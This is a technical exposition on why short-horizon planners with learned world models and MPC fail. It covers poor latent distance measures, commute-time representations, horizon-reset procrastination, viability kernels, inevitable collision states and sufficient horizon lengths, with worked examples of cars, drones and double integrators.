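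A poor measure of distance can cause similar trouble even in open space. Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, studied a version of LeWM on the two-room doorway task. The planner looked 25 steps ahead and reached 94 per cent of goals that were 25 steps away, but only 26 per cent of those 100 steps away. The model's predictions were not the main problem. Even 75 steps ahead, the prediction error was only 19 per cent of the error from assuming that nothing had moved. But the latent distance stopped rising with the true distance:

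| True distance (arena units) | Average latent distance |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.9 |
| 20–40 | 18.5 |
| 60–80 | 20.0 |
| 100–120 | 20.7 |
| 150–300 | 19.9 |

Beyond about 120 units, the planner could lower its cost by moving away from the goal. In 26 of the 37 failed episodes, the agent finished further from the goal than it had started.

Singh then changed only the score, keeping the model and the 25-step window. A linear formula could recover the agent's position from the latent representation, and scoring plans by the distance between recovered positions raised success on the 100-step goals from 26 to 88 per cent. Scoring them with a small network trained to estimate how many steps separate two recorded images raised it to 98 per cent. For pairs of points equally far apart, this network's estimate was about 24 per cent higher when the wall lay between them, while the original latent cost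 was 4 per cent lower.

Using the recovered positions removed most of the failures, even though those positions don't account for the wall. The larger fault here was therefore a poor measure of straight-line distance. The detour around the wall explains at most the remaining ten percentage points, or five of 50 episodes.

The step estimator did worse on the weights that LeWM's developers released. With those weights, the planner reached 14 per cent of the distant goals using the original score, 34 per cent using the step estimator and 70 per cent using the recovered positions. Singh attributes the estimator's weaker result to this model's predictions drifting further from real images, because the estimator is unreliable on predictions that have drifted. Singh tested one environment and one training run of each model, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to other tasks.

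In Gao and colleagues' doorway experiment with exact dynamics, most episodes failed because CEM had sampled no successful sequence. The score may be why it had none, because CEM keeps narrowing its samples towards whatever scores well. If the score favours moving into the wall, CEM may stop sampling successful sequences after a few rounds. When a sample did contain successful sequences, they made up 93 to 95 per cent of it, which suggests that Gao and colleagues counted them after CEM had narrowed its search.

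### Building travel time into the representation

*Learning Commute-Time-Preserving World Models for Planning* (Hauri, Buttaroni and colleagues, 2026) trains the representation so that its distances reflect travel time, instead of correcting the score afterwards. It uses the commute time $C(s, s')$, the average number of steps a random walk takes to get from $s$ to $s'$ and back.

For example, a corridor ten steps long might be bent like a hairpin, so that its two ends are next to each other with a wall between them. If a walker moves forward or back at random at each point, the commute time between two points $d$ steps apart is $20d$, which is 20 for neighbouring points and 200 for the two ends. Starting at one end, a planner that minimises straight-line distance to the other end gains nothing by moving, but one that minimises commute time improves its score with every step along the corridor.

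Commute times have a convenient property. It is possible to place the states in a space, with coordinates $\psi(s)$, where

$$C(s, s') = \lVert \psi(s) - \psi(s') \rVert^2,$$

so a planner can keep using ordinary squared distance. To learn such coordinates from images, the method trains an encoder, which turns each image into a point $z$, together with a predictor $T$ of how each action moves that point. Training minimises the average of

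$$\lVert (z' - z) - T(z,a) \rVert^2 + \beta \lVert T(z,a) \rVert^2$$

minus a multiple of $\log\det\Sigma$, where $z'$ is the next point and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of all the points. The first term makes the predictions accurate and the second keeps consecutive states close together. The $\log\det\Sigma$ term stops the encoder from mapping every image to the same point. Hauri and colleagues prove that the minimum gives distances proportional to commute time, up to the number of dimensions available, if the dynamics are deterministic and reversible.

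On the project's web page, *Commute-Time World Models*, Hauri and colleagues compare the method with LeWM after ten passes through the training data. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Task | LeWM, goal 25 steps away | Commute-time model, 25 steps | LeWM, 100 steps | Commute-time model, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms with a doorway | 88.8 | 100.0 | 17.3 | 98.3 |
| Maze (PointMaze) | 68.5 | 100.0 | 28.2 | 98.8 |
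| Arm with several objects (Scene) | 69.3 | 82.3 | 40.3 | 57.5 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block (PushT) | 91.5 | 92.2 | 15.3 | 26.5 |

The method nearly solves both navigation tasks at 100 steps but still fails on most distant goals in the block-pushing task. Commute time may suit navigation better than block-pushing. It is the same in both directions, so it cannot represent an action that is easy to do and hard to undo, such as knocking something over. It also describes a random walk, which reaches a place more quickly if many routes lead there, while a planner needs only one good route. The comparison doesn't show how much of the remaining failure comes from the distance measure and how much from the search or the model.

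### Approaching the goal without arriving

Replanning causes another problem when the score counts only where the plan ends. Suppose a robot is 1 metre from its goal and could get there in one step, but scores five-step plans by their final distance from the goal. Going straight there and waiting scores zero, and so does covering a fifth of the distance at each step, because both plans end at the goal. If the planner keeps choosing the slow plan, the robot moves 20 centimetres, replans with another five steps, and then covers only a fifth of the remaining distance. After ten steps it is still 11 centimetres away, and it never reaches the goal.

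The model is perfect and every plan is optimal for its window. Executing the first plan to the end would have taken the robot to the goal in five steps. Lengthening the horizon is the usual test for truncation error, but here it makes the result worse. With ten-step plans, the robot is still 35 centimetres from the goal after ten steps. Penalising distance at every step removes the tie, because the direct plan then has a total penalty of 0 and the slow one has a total of $0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 2$.

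In *LePlanner*, Bansal, Naphade and colleagues (2026) found this behaviour in a trained controller and called it horizon-reset procrastination. Their neural network proposes a plan of five blocks of five actions each, and revises the plan by running it through LeWM. They first trained it mainly to be close to the goal at the end of the fifth block. On the block-pushing task, it succeeded in 88 per cent of episodes when it carried out all five blocks before replanning, but in only 52 per cent when it replanned after every block. They suspected a bug, because more frequent feedback should have helped.

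They found that the controller's plans came closest to the goal at the fifth block even when the goal was only one block away. For such a goal, a plan that put off arriving and a plan that arrived at once and stayed there had the same distance at the fifth block, 0.0140 in latent units, so the end-of-plan term could not separate them. The distance after each replan roughly followed

$$D_{n+1} = 0.579\,D_n + 0.041,$$

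which settles at $0.041/(1 - 0.579) \approx 0.097$. In the example with the robot, the distance shrinks towards zero, but here the constant term keeps the controller a fixed distance away. Quadrupling the number of actions allowed, from 50 to 200, therefore made no difference to the success rate.

To correct this, Bansal and colleagues changed the training objective. Each training goal was a state that a recorded run had reached after $q$ blocks, with $q$ between one and five, and they measured the distance to it at block $q$ instead of always at block five. The controller did not receive $q$ as an input. Success when replanning after every block rose from 52 to 94 per cent, and the distance at which the controller settled fell to about 0.039. In eleven further sets of 50 episodes, success ranged from 88 to 100 per cent.

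The gap was even larger for CEM on the same task. It succeeded in 34 per cent of episodes when it replanned after every block and 90 per cent when it executed the whole plan. Procrastination is a plausible explanation because CEM also scored plans by their final distance, but Bansal and colleagues did not test it.

### Starting the solver somewhere else

A solver that improves a single plan can give very different results from different starting plans. Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, measured how much the starting plan affects safety. Like the derivative-based solvers in the last section, successive convexification repeatedly solves a simplified problem near its current plan. It linearises the constraints as well as the dynamics, so each simplified problem is convex and any local optimum is also a global one.

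Younger used it to steer a simulated robot to a series of goals among hazards, with a world model learned from recorded data. Each plan covered ten steps, with a constraint at every step that limited how quickly the robot could approach a hazard. An episode ended at the first violation.

At first, the solver started each plan from the previous one, moved forward by a step, as is common in MPC because the old plan is usually close to a good new one. The robot violated a safety rule in 58 per cent of episodes. Younger then ran a small MPPI search before each solve, with six rounds of 512 sequences, and started the solver from the better of the sampled plan and the old one. The violation rate fell to 21 per cent. Both versions used the same models, window and constraints in 240 matched pairs of episodes, so the starting plan made the difference. If the old plan passes a hazard on the wrong side,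 the solver may stay on that side. Some of the bad plans may also have been unfinished, because the solver stopped after at most 40 iterations.

The convex solver itself added little safety. MPPI and CEM each had a violation rate of 25 per cent in the main comparison when given enough samples to use about the same computing time. Their average violation rates across all six ten-step models that Younger trained were within one percentage point of the combined method's.

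Successive convexification can, however, report whether it has reached a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) point, where the plan meets the constraints and, to first order, no small permitted change improves it. On the models in the main comparison, the solver reached one at 58 to 97 per cent of steps, depending on the task and how much clearance Younger required around hazards. The 12.8-metre route round the northern end of the wall would pass the same check, although a 10.2-metre route exists. A KKT point therefore shows that the solver has finished, but the window may still contain a much better plan, and the chosen plan may still lead the robot into trouble after the window ends.

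Sometimes the solver converged to a plan that still broke a constraint, which suggests that there was no safe plan nearby. This became more common as Younger increased the required clearance, rising from 1 to 12 per cent of steps on the easier task and from 0 to 26 per cent on the harder one. When a sampling planner finds no safe sequence, the failure doesn't show whether none exists or the planner drew too few samples. For every planner, at least 93 per cent of violations came within ten steps of a plan that the model had already predicted would break the safety constraint, by which time the robot may have had no safe plan left.

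## States from which harm can no longer be avoided

A system can satisfy every constraint now and still be certain to break one later. *The region of inevitable collision* (LaValle, 2020) gives the example of a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h, 2 metres from a wall. It has not hit anything yet, but neither braking nor steering can prevent the crash. A planner with a short horizon can drive into such a state because its plan may end before the crash.

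### A car with a two-second horizon

Suppose the car from the first section is travelling at 20 m/s towards a wall that it cannot steer round. Braking at its limit of 5 m/s², it takes four seconds to stop. *A Short Paper about Motion Safety* (Fraichard, 2007) gives the stopping distance of a vehicle with speed $v$ and maximum braking $a$ as $v^2/2a$, which is 40 metres for this car. If the car is closer to the wall than that, it will crash.

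A planner whose horizon $T$ is shorter than the stopping time checks only part of this manoeuvre. Under full braking, the car covers

$$d_T = vT - \tfrac{1}{2}aT^2$$

within the plan. For $T = 2$ seconds this is 30 metres, and the car is still moving at 10 m/s when the plan ends. The planner requires only that the car stays clear of the wall until then. So between 40 and 30 metres from the wall it still finds a legal plan (one that meets every constraint within the horizon), although the crash is already unavoidable. From 35 metres, even full braking leaves the car hitting the wall at 7 m/s.

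| Horizon | Distance covered under full braking | Speed when the plan ends | Range in which a legal plan exists but a crash is certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 17.5 m | 15 m/s | 22.5 m |
| 2 s | 30 m | 10 m/s | 10 m |
| 3 s | 37.5 m | 5 m/s | 2.5 m |
| 4 s | 40 m | 0 | none |

The last column gives the distance the car still needs to stop after the plan ends, $(v - aT)^2/2a$. With a four-second horizon, this distance is zero at 20 m/s and 10 metres at 30 m/s.

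### Viable, feasible and recursively feasible

The mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin developed a general theory of such situations. A state is viable if some sequence of permitted inputs keeps the system within its constraints forever. The viability kernel is the set of all viable states. Aubin's *Viability Theory* (2011) defines it for both discrete-time and continuous-time systems. Boccia, Grüne and Worthmann write the kernel as $F_\infty$ in *Stability and feasibility of state-constrained linear MPC without stabilizing terminal constraints*. The $N$-step feasible set $F_N$ contains the states from which some plan satisfies the constraints for $N$ steps, including at the last predicted state.

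A plan that is legal for $N+1$ steps is also legal for its first $N$, so the sets are nested:

$$X = F_0 \supseteq F_1 \supseteq F_2 \supseteq \dots \supseteq F_\infty.$$

If the dynamics are continuous and the constraint sets are closed and bounded, the feasible sets shrink towards the viable set as $N$ grows. The states in $F_N$ but outside $F_\infty$ are the dangerous ones, because the planner can find a plan that meets the constraints within its horizon even though failure is certain. For the car at 20 m/s with a two-second horizon, these states are the positions between 30 and 40 metres from the wall.

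In robotics, Fraichard and Asama's *Inevitable collision states* (2004) defines an inevitable collision state as one from which the robot eventually hits an obstacle, fixed or moving, whatever path it follows. If avoiding collisions is the only constraint, inevitable collision states are exactly the non-viable states, apart from those in which the robot is already touching an obstacle. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) states the same equivalence. Viability also covers other constraints, such as a temperature limit on a reactor.

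A controller is recursively feasible on a set of starting states if its planning problem has a solution at every later step. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) notes that the viability kernel is the largest set on which this is possible. But starting in the kernel does not guarantee recursive feasibility, because the planner may choose an input that takes the system out of the kernel.

| Term | What has to be true | What it depends on |
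|---|---|---|
| Viable state | Some inputs satisfy the constraints forever | Dynamics, constraints and input limits |
| Inevitable collision state | Every permitted sequence of inputs leads to a collision | Dynamics, obstacles and input limits |
| $N$-step feasible state | Some inputs satisfy the constraints for $N$ steps | The same, plus the horizon |
| Recursive feasibility | The planner's own choices always lead to another solvable problem | The same, plus the objective and the optimiser |

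A short prediction horizon can lead a controller into a non-viable state, but it does not change which states are viable. *Residual Neural Terminal Constraint for MPC-based Collision Avoidance in Dynamic Environments* (2025) blurs this distinction by listing short horizons, along with long braking distances and limited steering, as reasons why a collision becomes unavoidable.

Grüne, in *NMPC without terminal constraints*, also defines strong feasibility, which requires every legal plan, not only the optimal one, to lead to another solvable problem. This matters when the solver runs out of time, because a controller that is recursively feasible when it applies the optimal plan may lose that property when it has to apply an unfinished one.

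A system in a viable state may still be unable to reach its target. Boccia and colleagues give the example $x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t)$, with both $x$ and $u$ between −1 and 1. At $x = 1$ the only permitted input is $u = -1$, which leaves the system at 1. The system therefore stays within its constraints but can never reach a target at 0.

### A drone that descends too fast

The double integrator is a standard model of an object whose acceleration the controller sets. Here it describes a drone that moves only up and down and has to hover level with a clifftop. Its height $p$ relative to the target and its vertical speed $v$ change as follows:

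$$p(t+1) = p(t) + v(t), \qquad v(t+1) = v(t) + u(t).$$

Both $p$ and $v$ must stay between −5 and 5, with the floor at $p = -5$, and the input $u$ must stay between −0.5 and 0.5. The stage cost is $p^2 + v^2 + 100u^2$, which penalises braking heavily. There is no terminal cost, and the last state only has to satisfy the ordinary constraints.

In a drone simulation, MPC fails with horizons of three and four steps. The drone descends so fast that it can no longer stop above the floor, and the planning problem becomes infeasible. With five steps, the drone reaches the target height, but its path is suboptimal over an infinite horizon.

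For example, suppose the drone is at the target height, 5 units above the floor, and descending at 1.9 units per step. If it brakes as hard as possible, it will descend by $1.9 + 1.4 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 4.6$ units and stop 0.4 units above the floor, so the state is viable. Solving the three-step problem gives inputs of about 0.29, 0.13 and 0. With these inputs, the drone descends by 1.9, 1.61 and 1.49 units and reaches the floor at the end of the plan, still descending at 1.49 units per step. This plan satisfies the constraints of the three-step problem and has a lower objective value than harder braking.

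The first input is optimal, but it takes the drone from a viable state to a non-viable one. The drone is now 3.1 units above the floor and descending at 1.61. Even with full braking, it would descend about 3.34 units in the next three steps, so no legal plan exists.

From the original state, a four-step planner brakes at the full 0.5 and keeps the drone viable, but it fails in the same way at higher speeds. A drone descending at 2.5 needs 7.5 units to stop. Under full braking it covers 6 units in three steps, 7 in four and 7.5 in five. So at 7.2 units above the floor, three-step and four-step planners find legal plans, while a five-step planner finds none.

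### Why braking time sets the horizon

With each extra step of horizon, the feasible set may shrink a little more. For some systems it stops shrinking after a known number of steps. Grüne's example is a double integrator whose position and speed must both stay between −1 and 1, with inputs between $-\bar u$ and $\bar u$:

$$x_1(t+1) = x_1(t) + x_2(t) + \tfrac{1}{2}u(t), \qquad x_2(t+1) = x_2(t) + u(t).$$

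The sets stop shrinking after about $1/\bar u$ steps, the time needed to brake from top speed. If the object is moving right, full braking reduces its speed by $\bar u$ per step, so it stops moving right within $1/\bar u$ steps, rounded up. Until then, no other plan keeps it further from the right-hand limit at any step.

If any legal plan covers that whole period, full braking is therefore legal too, and the object can then rest inside the limit forever. (Full braking in the last step may leave it drifting slowly backwards, but the next input can cancel this.) A state with such a plan is viable, so a longer horizon would not exclude any more states. The same argument applies to the left limit. The horizon must last at least as long as it takes to brake from the highest permitted speed.

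The lecture notes *Recursive feasibility* give a computed example that agrees with this rule. The system is nearly the same, with a coefficient of 0.4 instead of 0.5 in the position equation, and the input limit is 0.25. The rule gives four steps. The table shows the area of each feasible set and the non-viable share of that set, calculated from the areas.

| Steps | Area of the feasible set | Non-viable share |
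|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.000 | 35.3% |
| 1 | 3.190 | 18.9% |
| 2 | 2.768 | 6.5% |
| 3 | 2.608 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 2.588 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.588 | 0 |

With a three-step horizon the gap is tiny, but one simulation in the notes starts inside it, at position −1 and speed 1. The highest speed at that position from which the object can still stay within the limit is 0.975. Full braking takes the object to positions −0.1, 0.55, 0.95 and then 1.1, so it crosses the limit at the fourth step, just after the plan ends. The controller brakes almost as hard as it can from the start, but one step later no plan satisfies the constraints. With an input limit of 0.3 instead, the object can stop in time and the problem remains feasible.

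The area of the gap can understate the risk, because a controller may spend much of its time near the edge of the feasible set. An optimiser often pushes a plan right up to a constraint, as the drone's planner did with the floor.

A horizon just long enough to identify every non-viable state can be one step too short to avoid them. After the first step of a legal $N$-step plan, only the remaining $N-1$ steps are known to be legal, so the new state must lie in $F_{N-1}$ but may lie outside $F_N$. If the sets have stopped shrinking by step $N_0$ and $N \ge N_0 + 1$, then $F_{N-1} = F_N$ and the next optimisation problem has a solution. This argument proves Grüne's theorem that a controller with such a horizon is strongly feasible.

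Suppose the car plans in steps of 0.1 seconds with a four-second horizon, and the wall is 41.98 metres away. One legal plan is to coast for the first step and then brake fully, which leaves the car 5 millimetres from the wall after four seconds. But after the first step the car is 39.98 metres from the wall at 20 m/s and needs 40 metres to stop. With 41 steps instead of 40, the planner would reject this plan.

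### Systems with no such limit

For unstable systems, the feasible sets may never stop shrinking. Take the system of Boccia and colleagues, $x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t)$, and keep the input between −1 and 1 but allow $x$ to range from −2 to 2. The viable states are those between −1 and 1. Beyond them, the system grows faster than the input can push it back. The $N$-step feasible states satisfy

$$|x| \le 1 + 2^{-N},$$

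so each extra step halves the gap but no finite horizon closes it. In a second, two-dimensional example from the lecture notes, the allowed area is 400. The feasible area falls to 69.4 after ten steps and approaches 64 only gradually, so 84 per cent of the allowed states are non-viable.

If another vehicle is coming straight towards the car at speed $v_b$ and will not stop, the car has to brake and then reverse until it matches that speed. Fraichard gives the distance needed as $(v + v_b)^2/2a$, which is 90 metres when the car is travelling at 20 m/s and the oncoming vehicle at 10 m/s. He accepts a horizon equal to the stopping time if everything else is stationary, but argues for an infinite horizon among moving objects because an unavoidable collision can lie arbitrarily far in the future.

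### The conditions for failure

The argument that a short horizon is unsafe rests on four conditions:

1. Each input can change the state only by a limited amount.
2. The system keeps moving towards a constraint while the inputs take effect.
3. The horizon is shorter than the time the system needs to recover.
4. The last predicted state has to satisfy only the ordinary constraints.

Together, these conditions allow a state to have a legal plan but no way to avoid failure. This could not happen if the car could stop instantly or if its planning horizon covered the whole stop. A suitable terminal set also prevents it, because the planner then rejects any plan that ends in a non-viable state.

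For the controller to enter the gap, its objective must also favour actions that lead there. The drone's heavy penalty on braking does this, as does a reward for speed in a car. A controller that always drives slowly may never approach the edge of the viable set, however short its horizon.

In *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance*, Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues (2026) measured how speed affects whether a simulated miniature racing car can still avoid an obstacle. They sampled 12,000 states around the obstacle and tested 22 emergency manoeuvres from each, using a learned model of the car. Among states in which the car was not already touching the obstacle, 2.60 per cent led to a collision whichever manoeuvre was used. The share was 0.34 per cent at speeds below 1 m/s and 4.37 per cent above 4 m/s. Simulating the manoeuvres for longer than half a second did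 not change the results, because every manoeuvre had stopped the car by then. This agrees with the braking-time rule, in a more realistic model.

These percentages depend on which states were sampled, so they do not give the chance that a racing car will reach an unsafe state. They also depend on which manoeuvres the test includes. With one manoeuvre, 6.53 per cent of the collision-free states appeared unsafe, compared with 2.61 per cent with eighteen. *Viability-Preserving Passive Torque Control* (2025) uses a simpler test for a robot arm, counting a state as viable only if the arm can brake to a stop without hitting itself. This test is cautious because it may reject a state from which the arm could avoid a collision by moving another way.

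### Will replanning correct the mistake?

Even a controller that replans many times a second can correct a short-sighted plan only while a safe response still exists. Lee warns that replanning does not automatically guarantee recursive feasibility, and *Data-driven Acceleration of MPC with Guarantees* (2025) calls the lack of this guarantee one of the main drawbacks of the standard method.

Suppose the car approaches the wall at 20 m/s and replans continuously with a two-second horizon. Each plan has the car brake at a constant rate, as gently as the constraint allows. At constant speed the car covers 40 metres in two seconds, so the wall does not affect the plan until it is 40 metres away. Full braking can prevent the crash only if it starts by then, but the planner brakes very gently because that is enough to satisfy the constraint for the next two seconds.

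The planner brakes harder as the wall gets closer and keeps finding legal plans for another 0.74 seconds. By then the car is 25.7 metres from the wall at 17.9 m/s, and it needs 31.9 metres to stop. Even with full braking, it hits the wall at 7.9 m/s. With a four-second horizon, the same planner starts braking 80 metres away, never brakes harder than 3.2 m/s² and stops at the wall.

Replanning works if each correction comes early enough, and with a suitable objective a controller may never leave the viable set. The drone's five-step planner, for example, succeeds without a terminal set. But to know in advance that a planner will succeed, the designer has to examine the path that repeated planning produces, because a legal plan at the start does not guarantee success.

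A robot's record of safe operation among people who can step aside is weak evidence that its planner is safe on its own. Fraichard reviewed robots that had guided visitors round museums and exhibitions without noticeable collision problems. Several used a method that allows only speeds at which the robot can stop before hitting an object, but treats moving objects as stationary. He conjectures that the robots avoided collisions only because people kept out of their way, but offers no measurements to support this.

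### Are most systems reversible?

LaValle notes that for driftless systems, which stay where they are when the input is zero, a collision is inevitable only if the robot is already in contact with an obstacle. A vehicle with momentum comes close to this at low speeds, because it can stop almost at once and so rarely reaches a point near a wall where it can no longer avoid hitting it. Its stopping distance grows with the square of its speed, so as it goes faster, a collision can soon become inevitable well before contact.

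The exception also assumes that the obstacles stay still. Suppose a robot with no momentum and a top speed of 1 m/s is in a narrow corridor. The only exit is a side door 10 metres ahead, and a cart is coming up behind at 2 m/s and will not stop. The robot needs ten seconds to reach the door, so it escapes only if the cart starts more than 10 metres behind. A planner with a three-second horizon finds a legal plan whenever the cart is more than 3 metres behind. If the cart starts between 3 and 10 metres behind, the planner therefore finds a legal plan even though the cart will hit the robot before it reaches the door.

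Some traps do not involve braking, such as LaValle's example of a small aeroplane that flies into a cave with a complicated network of corridors. The aeroplane may be able to fly for some time but have no way to avoid an eventual crash. LaValle contrasts this with a car that cannot reverse out of a dead-end alley. The car's state is viable because it can stop and wait without hitting anything.

### Do soft constraints solve it?

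Engineers often make constraints soft to stop the optimiser from failing. Instead of requiring $g(x_i) \le 0$, where $g$ is negative at a safe distance from the wall, the planner requires

$$g(x_i) \le s_i, \qquad s_i \ge 0,$$

and adds a penalty to the cost for the slack $s_i$. If the other constraints can be satisfied, the problem now always has a solution, because the planner can use as much slack as it needs.

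A soft constraint is useful in an emergency. If the car is 25 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, a two-second planner with a hard constraint finds no plan and may return nothing usable. With a soft constraint and a large enough penalty on slack, the planner will brake fully and reduce the impact speed to about 12 m/s. But the soft constraint does nothing to prevent the emergency, because between 40 and 30 metres from the wall a legal two-second plan still exists. The planner can keep the slack at zero, so the penalty doesn't make it brake any earlier.

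Vamsi and colleagues also tested a safety filter that could relax its learned safety constraints but not its limits on steering and acceleration. Its optimisation problem had a solution at all 74,590 control steps in their racing tests. When the filter corrected a learned controller, the car still collided in three of 200 runs at 3.5 m/s and one of 200 at 4 m/s. These collisions show that a car can crash even when the optimisation problem has a solution at every step. They are not evidence about the horizon, because errors in the learned models may have caused them.

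## How long a horizon is long enough

A horizon that covers the braking time keeps a car out of states in which a crash is certain, but it does not guarantee that the controller will reach its target or do so efficiently. Designers often add a terminal cost and a terminal set to secure both, though some control theorists argue that neither is needed if the horizon is long enough. They can calculate a sufficient length, which depends on how quickly the system can settle.

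### Measuring how slowly a system settles

Suppose the system can rest at its target at no cost, and every allowed state is viable. Let $V_N(x)$ be the lowest cost of an $N$-step plan from $x$ with no terminal cost or terminal set, and let $\ell^*(x) = \min_u \ell(x,u)$ be the cheapest possible stage cost at $x$. Grüne assumes that some number $\gamma$ satisfies

$$V_N(x) \le \gamma\, \ell^*(x)$$

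for every allowed $x$ and every $N \ge 2$. However long the plan is, its lowest total cost is then at most $\gamma$ times the cheapest cost of the present step.

For example, if suitable inputs can cut the stage cost by 20 per cent at every step, the total is at most $1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + \dots = 5$ times the first cost, so $\gamma = 5$. More generally, if the stage cost after $k$ steps is at most $C\sigma^k$ times its starting value, with $\sigma < 1$, then $\gamma = C/(1-\sigma)$. The factor $C$ allows for costs that rise before they fall, as on a detour. A system has a large $\gamma$ if it settles slowly or if its time step is very short, because the cost then falls less in each step. Halving the time step in the first example raises $\gamma$ from 5 to about 9.5.

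For the point on a line in the first section, $\ell^*(x) = x^2$ and the value function is $1.618x^2$, so $\gamma = 1.618$.

### Why a long window makes the system settle

The proof compares the best plan now with the best plan one step later. Let $\ell_0, \ell_1, \dots, \ell_{N-1}$ be the stage costs along the best plan from the present state.

1. These $N$ costs add up to at most $\gamma \ell_0$, so at least one of them, $\ell_p$, is no more than $\gamma \ell_0 / N$. If $N > \gamma$, this cheap step is not the first one.
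2. The assumption also holds at the cheap state, so the best plan from there costs at most $\gamma \ell_p$, whatever its length.
3. After the controller applies its first input, one possible new plan follows the old one to the cheap state and then takes the best continuation. It costs at most $\ell_1 + \dots + \ell_{p-1} + \gamma \ell_p$.
4. The old plan cost at least $\ell_0 + \ell_1 + \dots + \ell_p$. The new optimum is therefore lower than the old one by at least $\ell_0 - (\gamma - 1)\ell_p$, which is at least $\alpha \ell_0$ with $\alpha = 1 - \gamma(\gamma-1)/N$.

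If $N > \gamma(\gamma - 1)$, then $\alpha$ is positive and the optimal cost of the window falls at every step by at least $\alpha$ times that step's stage cost. Because the window's optimal cost cannot fall below zero, the stage costs must shrink to zero and the system settles at its target. Adding up the decreases also shows that the total cost is at most $1/\alpha$ times the lowest possible cost, $V(x(0))$.

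For $\gamma = 5$, this argument requires 21 steps, which is more than necessary because it uses only the average cost of a step. In an optimal plan, the total cost from any step onward is at most $\gamma$ times the cost of that step, so each step accounts for at least a fraction $1/\gamma$ of the remaining cost. The remaining cost therefore falls by at least 20 per cent per step, and with this bound the same proof needs only 15 steps.

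### The shortest horizon with a guarantee

Grüne also gives the result of using every possible switching point $p$ at once. Finding the worst case is then a linear optimisation problem with an exact solution,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{(\gamma-1)^N}{\gamma^{N-1} - (\gamma-1)^{N-1}},$$

which is positive when

$$N > 2 + \frac{\ln(\gamma-1)}{\ln\gamma - \ln(\gamma-1)}.$$

| $\gamma$ | Possible fall in stage cost per step (with $C = 1$) | Shortest horizon guaranteed to settle | Shortest horizon guaranteed to cost at most 25% above the optimum |
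|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 20% | 9 | 15 |
| 10 | 10% | 23 | 38 |

For $\gamma = 5$ and $N = 15$, $\alpha$ is about 0.82, so the controller's cost is at most about 1.23 times the lowest possible cost. At $N = 9$ the controller is guaranteed to settle, but its cost is only guaranteed to be within a factor of about five of the lowest possible.

For large $\gamma$, the required horizon grows roughly as $\gamma \ln \gamma$. If the controller carries out the first half of each plan before replanning, the required horizon grows only in proportion to $\gamma$, but the controller reacts more slowly to disturbances. Grüne also describes a refinement for short time steps, which uses the fact that the state cannot change much in one step.

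The bound is sharp in a limited sense. With a shorter horizon, at least one system with the same $\gamma$ fails to settle, but many others may still settle. For the point on a line, the bound requires two steps, and the earlier table shows that one step fails and two succeed. If the stage cost is $x^2 + 20u^2$ instead, $\gamma$ is exactly 5 and the bound requires nine steps. A two-step planner still brings the point to the target, because it covers about 5 per cent of the remaining distance at each step, but its total cost is 2.2 times the minimum. The nine-step planner's total cost is only about 0.1 per cent above the minimum, far less than the guarantee allows.

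### When no horizon is long enough

A robot with two driven wheels cannot roll sideways, so to correct a small sideways error $y$ it has to turn, drive and turn back. Suppose the stage cost is a sum of squared errors and squared inputs. Turning through a small angle and driving a short distance moves the robot sideways by roughly the product of the two, so the sum of squared inputs is roughly proportional to $y$. Standing still adds only $y^2$ to the cost at each step. For any fixed horizon, standing still therefore has the lowest cost when $y$ is small enough, and the robot never corrects the error.

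*Model Predictive Control of Non-Holonomic Vehicles* (2022) examines when this happens in a wider class of vehicles, including cars and robots with trailers. A robot that stands still for $N$ steps accumulates $N$ times its present stage cost, so no single $\gamma$ in the theory above works for every $N$. The remedy is to change the stage cost. *Model Predictive Control* (2026) describes stage costs that raise different errors to different powers. One example squares the sideways error $y$ and raises the other errors and the inputs to the fourth power, which makes the cost of correcting $y$ proportional to $y^2$, like the cost of the error itself.

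### Keeping the planning problem solvable

So far we have assumed that every allowed state is viable. Grüne also treats systems with non-viable states, as long as they can stay within their constraints forever in some region around the target. The $\gamma$ assumption must still hold wherever a legal plan exists.

Suppose the stage cost is at least $M$ everywhere outside that region, and the best plan from the starting state costs at most $c$. Because costs shrink along an optimal plan, the last one is at most

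$$\gamma \left(\frac{\gamma-1}{\gamma}\right)^{N-1} c.$$

Once $N$ is large enough to bring this below $M$, the plan must reach the region where the system can stay. The planner could then extend the plan forever without breaking a constraint, so the whole path is viable. If $N$ also satisfies the earlier bound, the optimal cost falls at each step and the same argument applies to the next plan, so the controller is recursively feasible.

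The horizon needed for this grows only with the logarithm of $c$. With $\gamma = 5$ and $M = 1$, it is 29 steps for a starting cost of 100 and 40 steps for 1,000. Unlike the braking-time rule, which covers every legal plan, this guarantee covers only optimal plans.

The assumption excludes some viable states from which the system cannot reach its target, such as $x = 1$ in the earlier example $x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t)$. The cost of a plan from there keeps growing with $N$, so no $\gamma$ is large enough.

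### Plans that take the turnpike

In many problems, the stage cost measures an operating expense, such as energy, instead of distance from a target. This is called economic MPC, and the $\gamma$ argument does not apply to it directly because the stage cost may never reach zero. A different property of optimal plans can still make a long horizon work.

Li and Guglielmi (2023), in *Strict Dissipativity and turnpike for LQ Optimal Control Problems with Possibly Boundary Reference*, describe the turnpike property as the tendency of optimal solutions to approach a reference state and stay near it most of the time. The name is an analogy with a long car journey, in which the driver joins a motorway, stays on it for most of the way and leaves near the destination. A truncated plan may leave the good steady state near its end even though it has no destination to reach, because the costs of leaving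 fall beyond the horizon.

One of Grüne's examples is again $x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t)$, now with a stage cost of $u^2$ and $x$ limited to between −0.5 and 0.5. The controller has to keep the state within these limits with as little effort as possible. Over an infinite horizon, the best strategy is to bring the state to 0, where it stays without effort. From $x = 0.5$, the best five-step plan instead goes through

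$$0.5,\quad 0.273,\quad 0.182,\quad 0.182,\quad 0.273,\quad 0.5.$$

The plan moves the state toward 0 and then lets it drift back to the limit, because holding it near 0 would take effort and bring no benefit before the plan ends. An MPC controller never carries out the second half, because it replans from 0.273, and the new plan also starts by moving the state toward 0.

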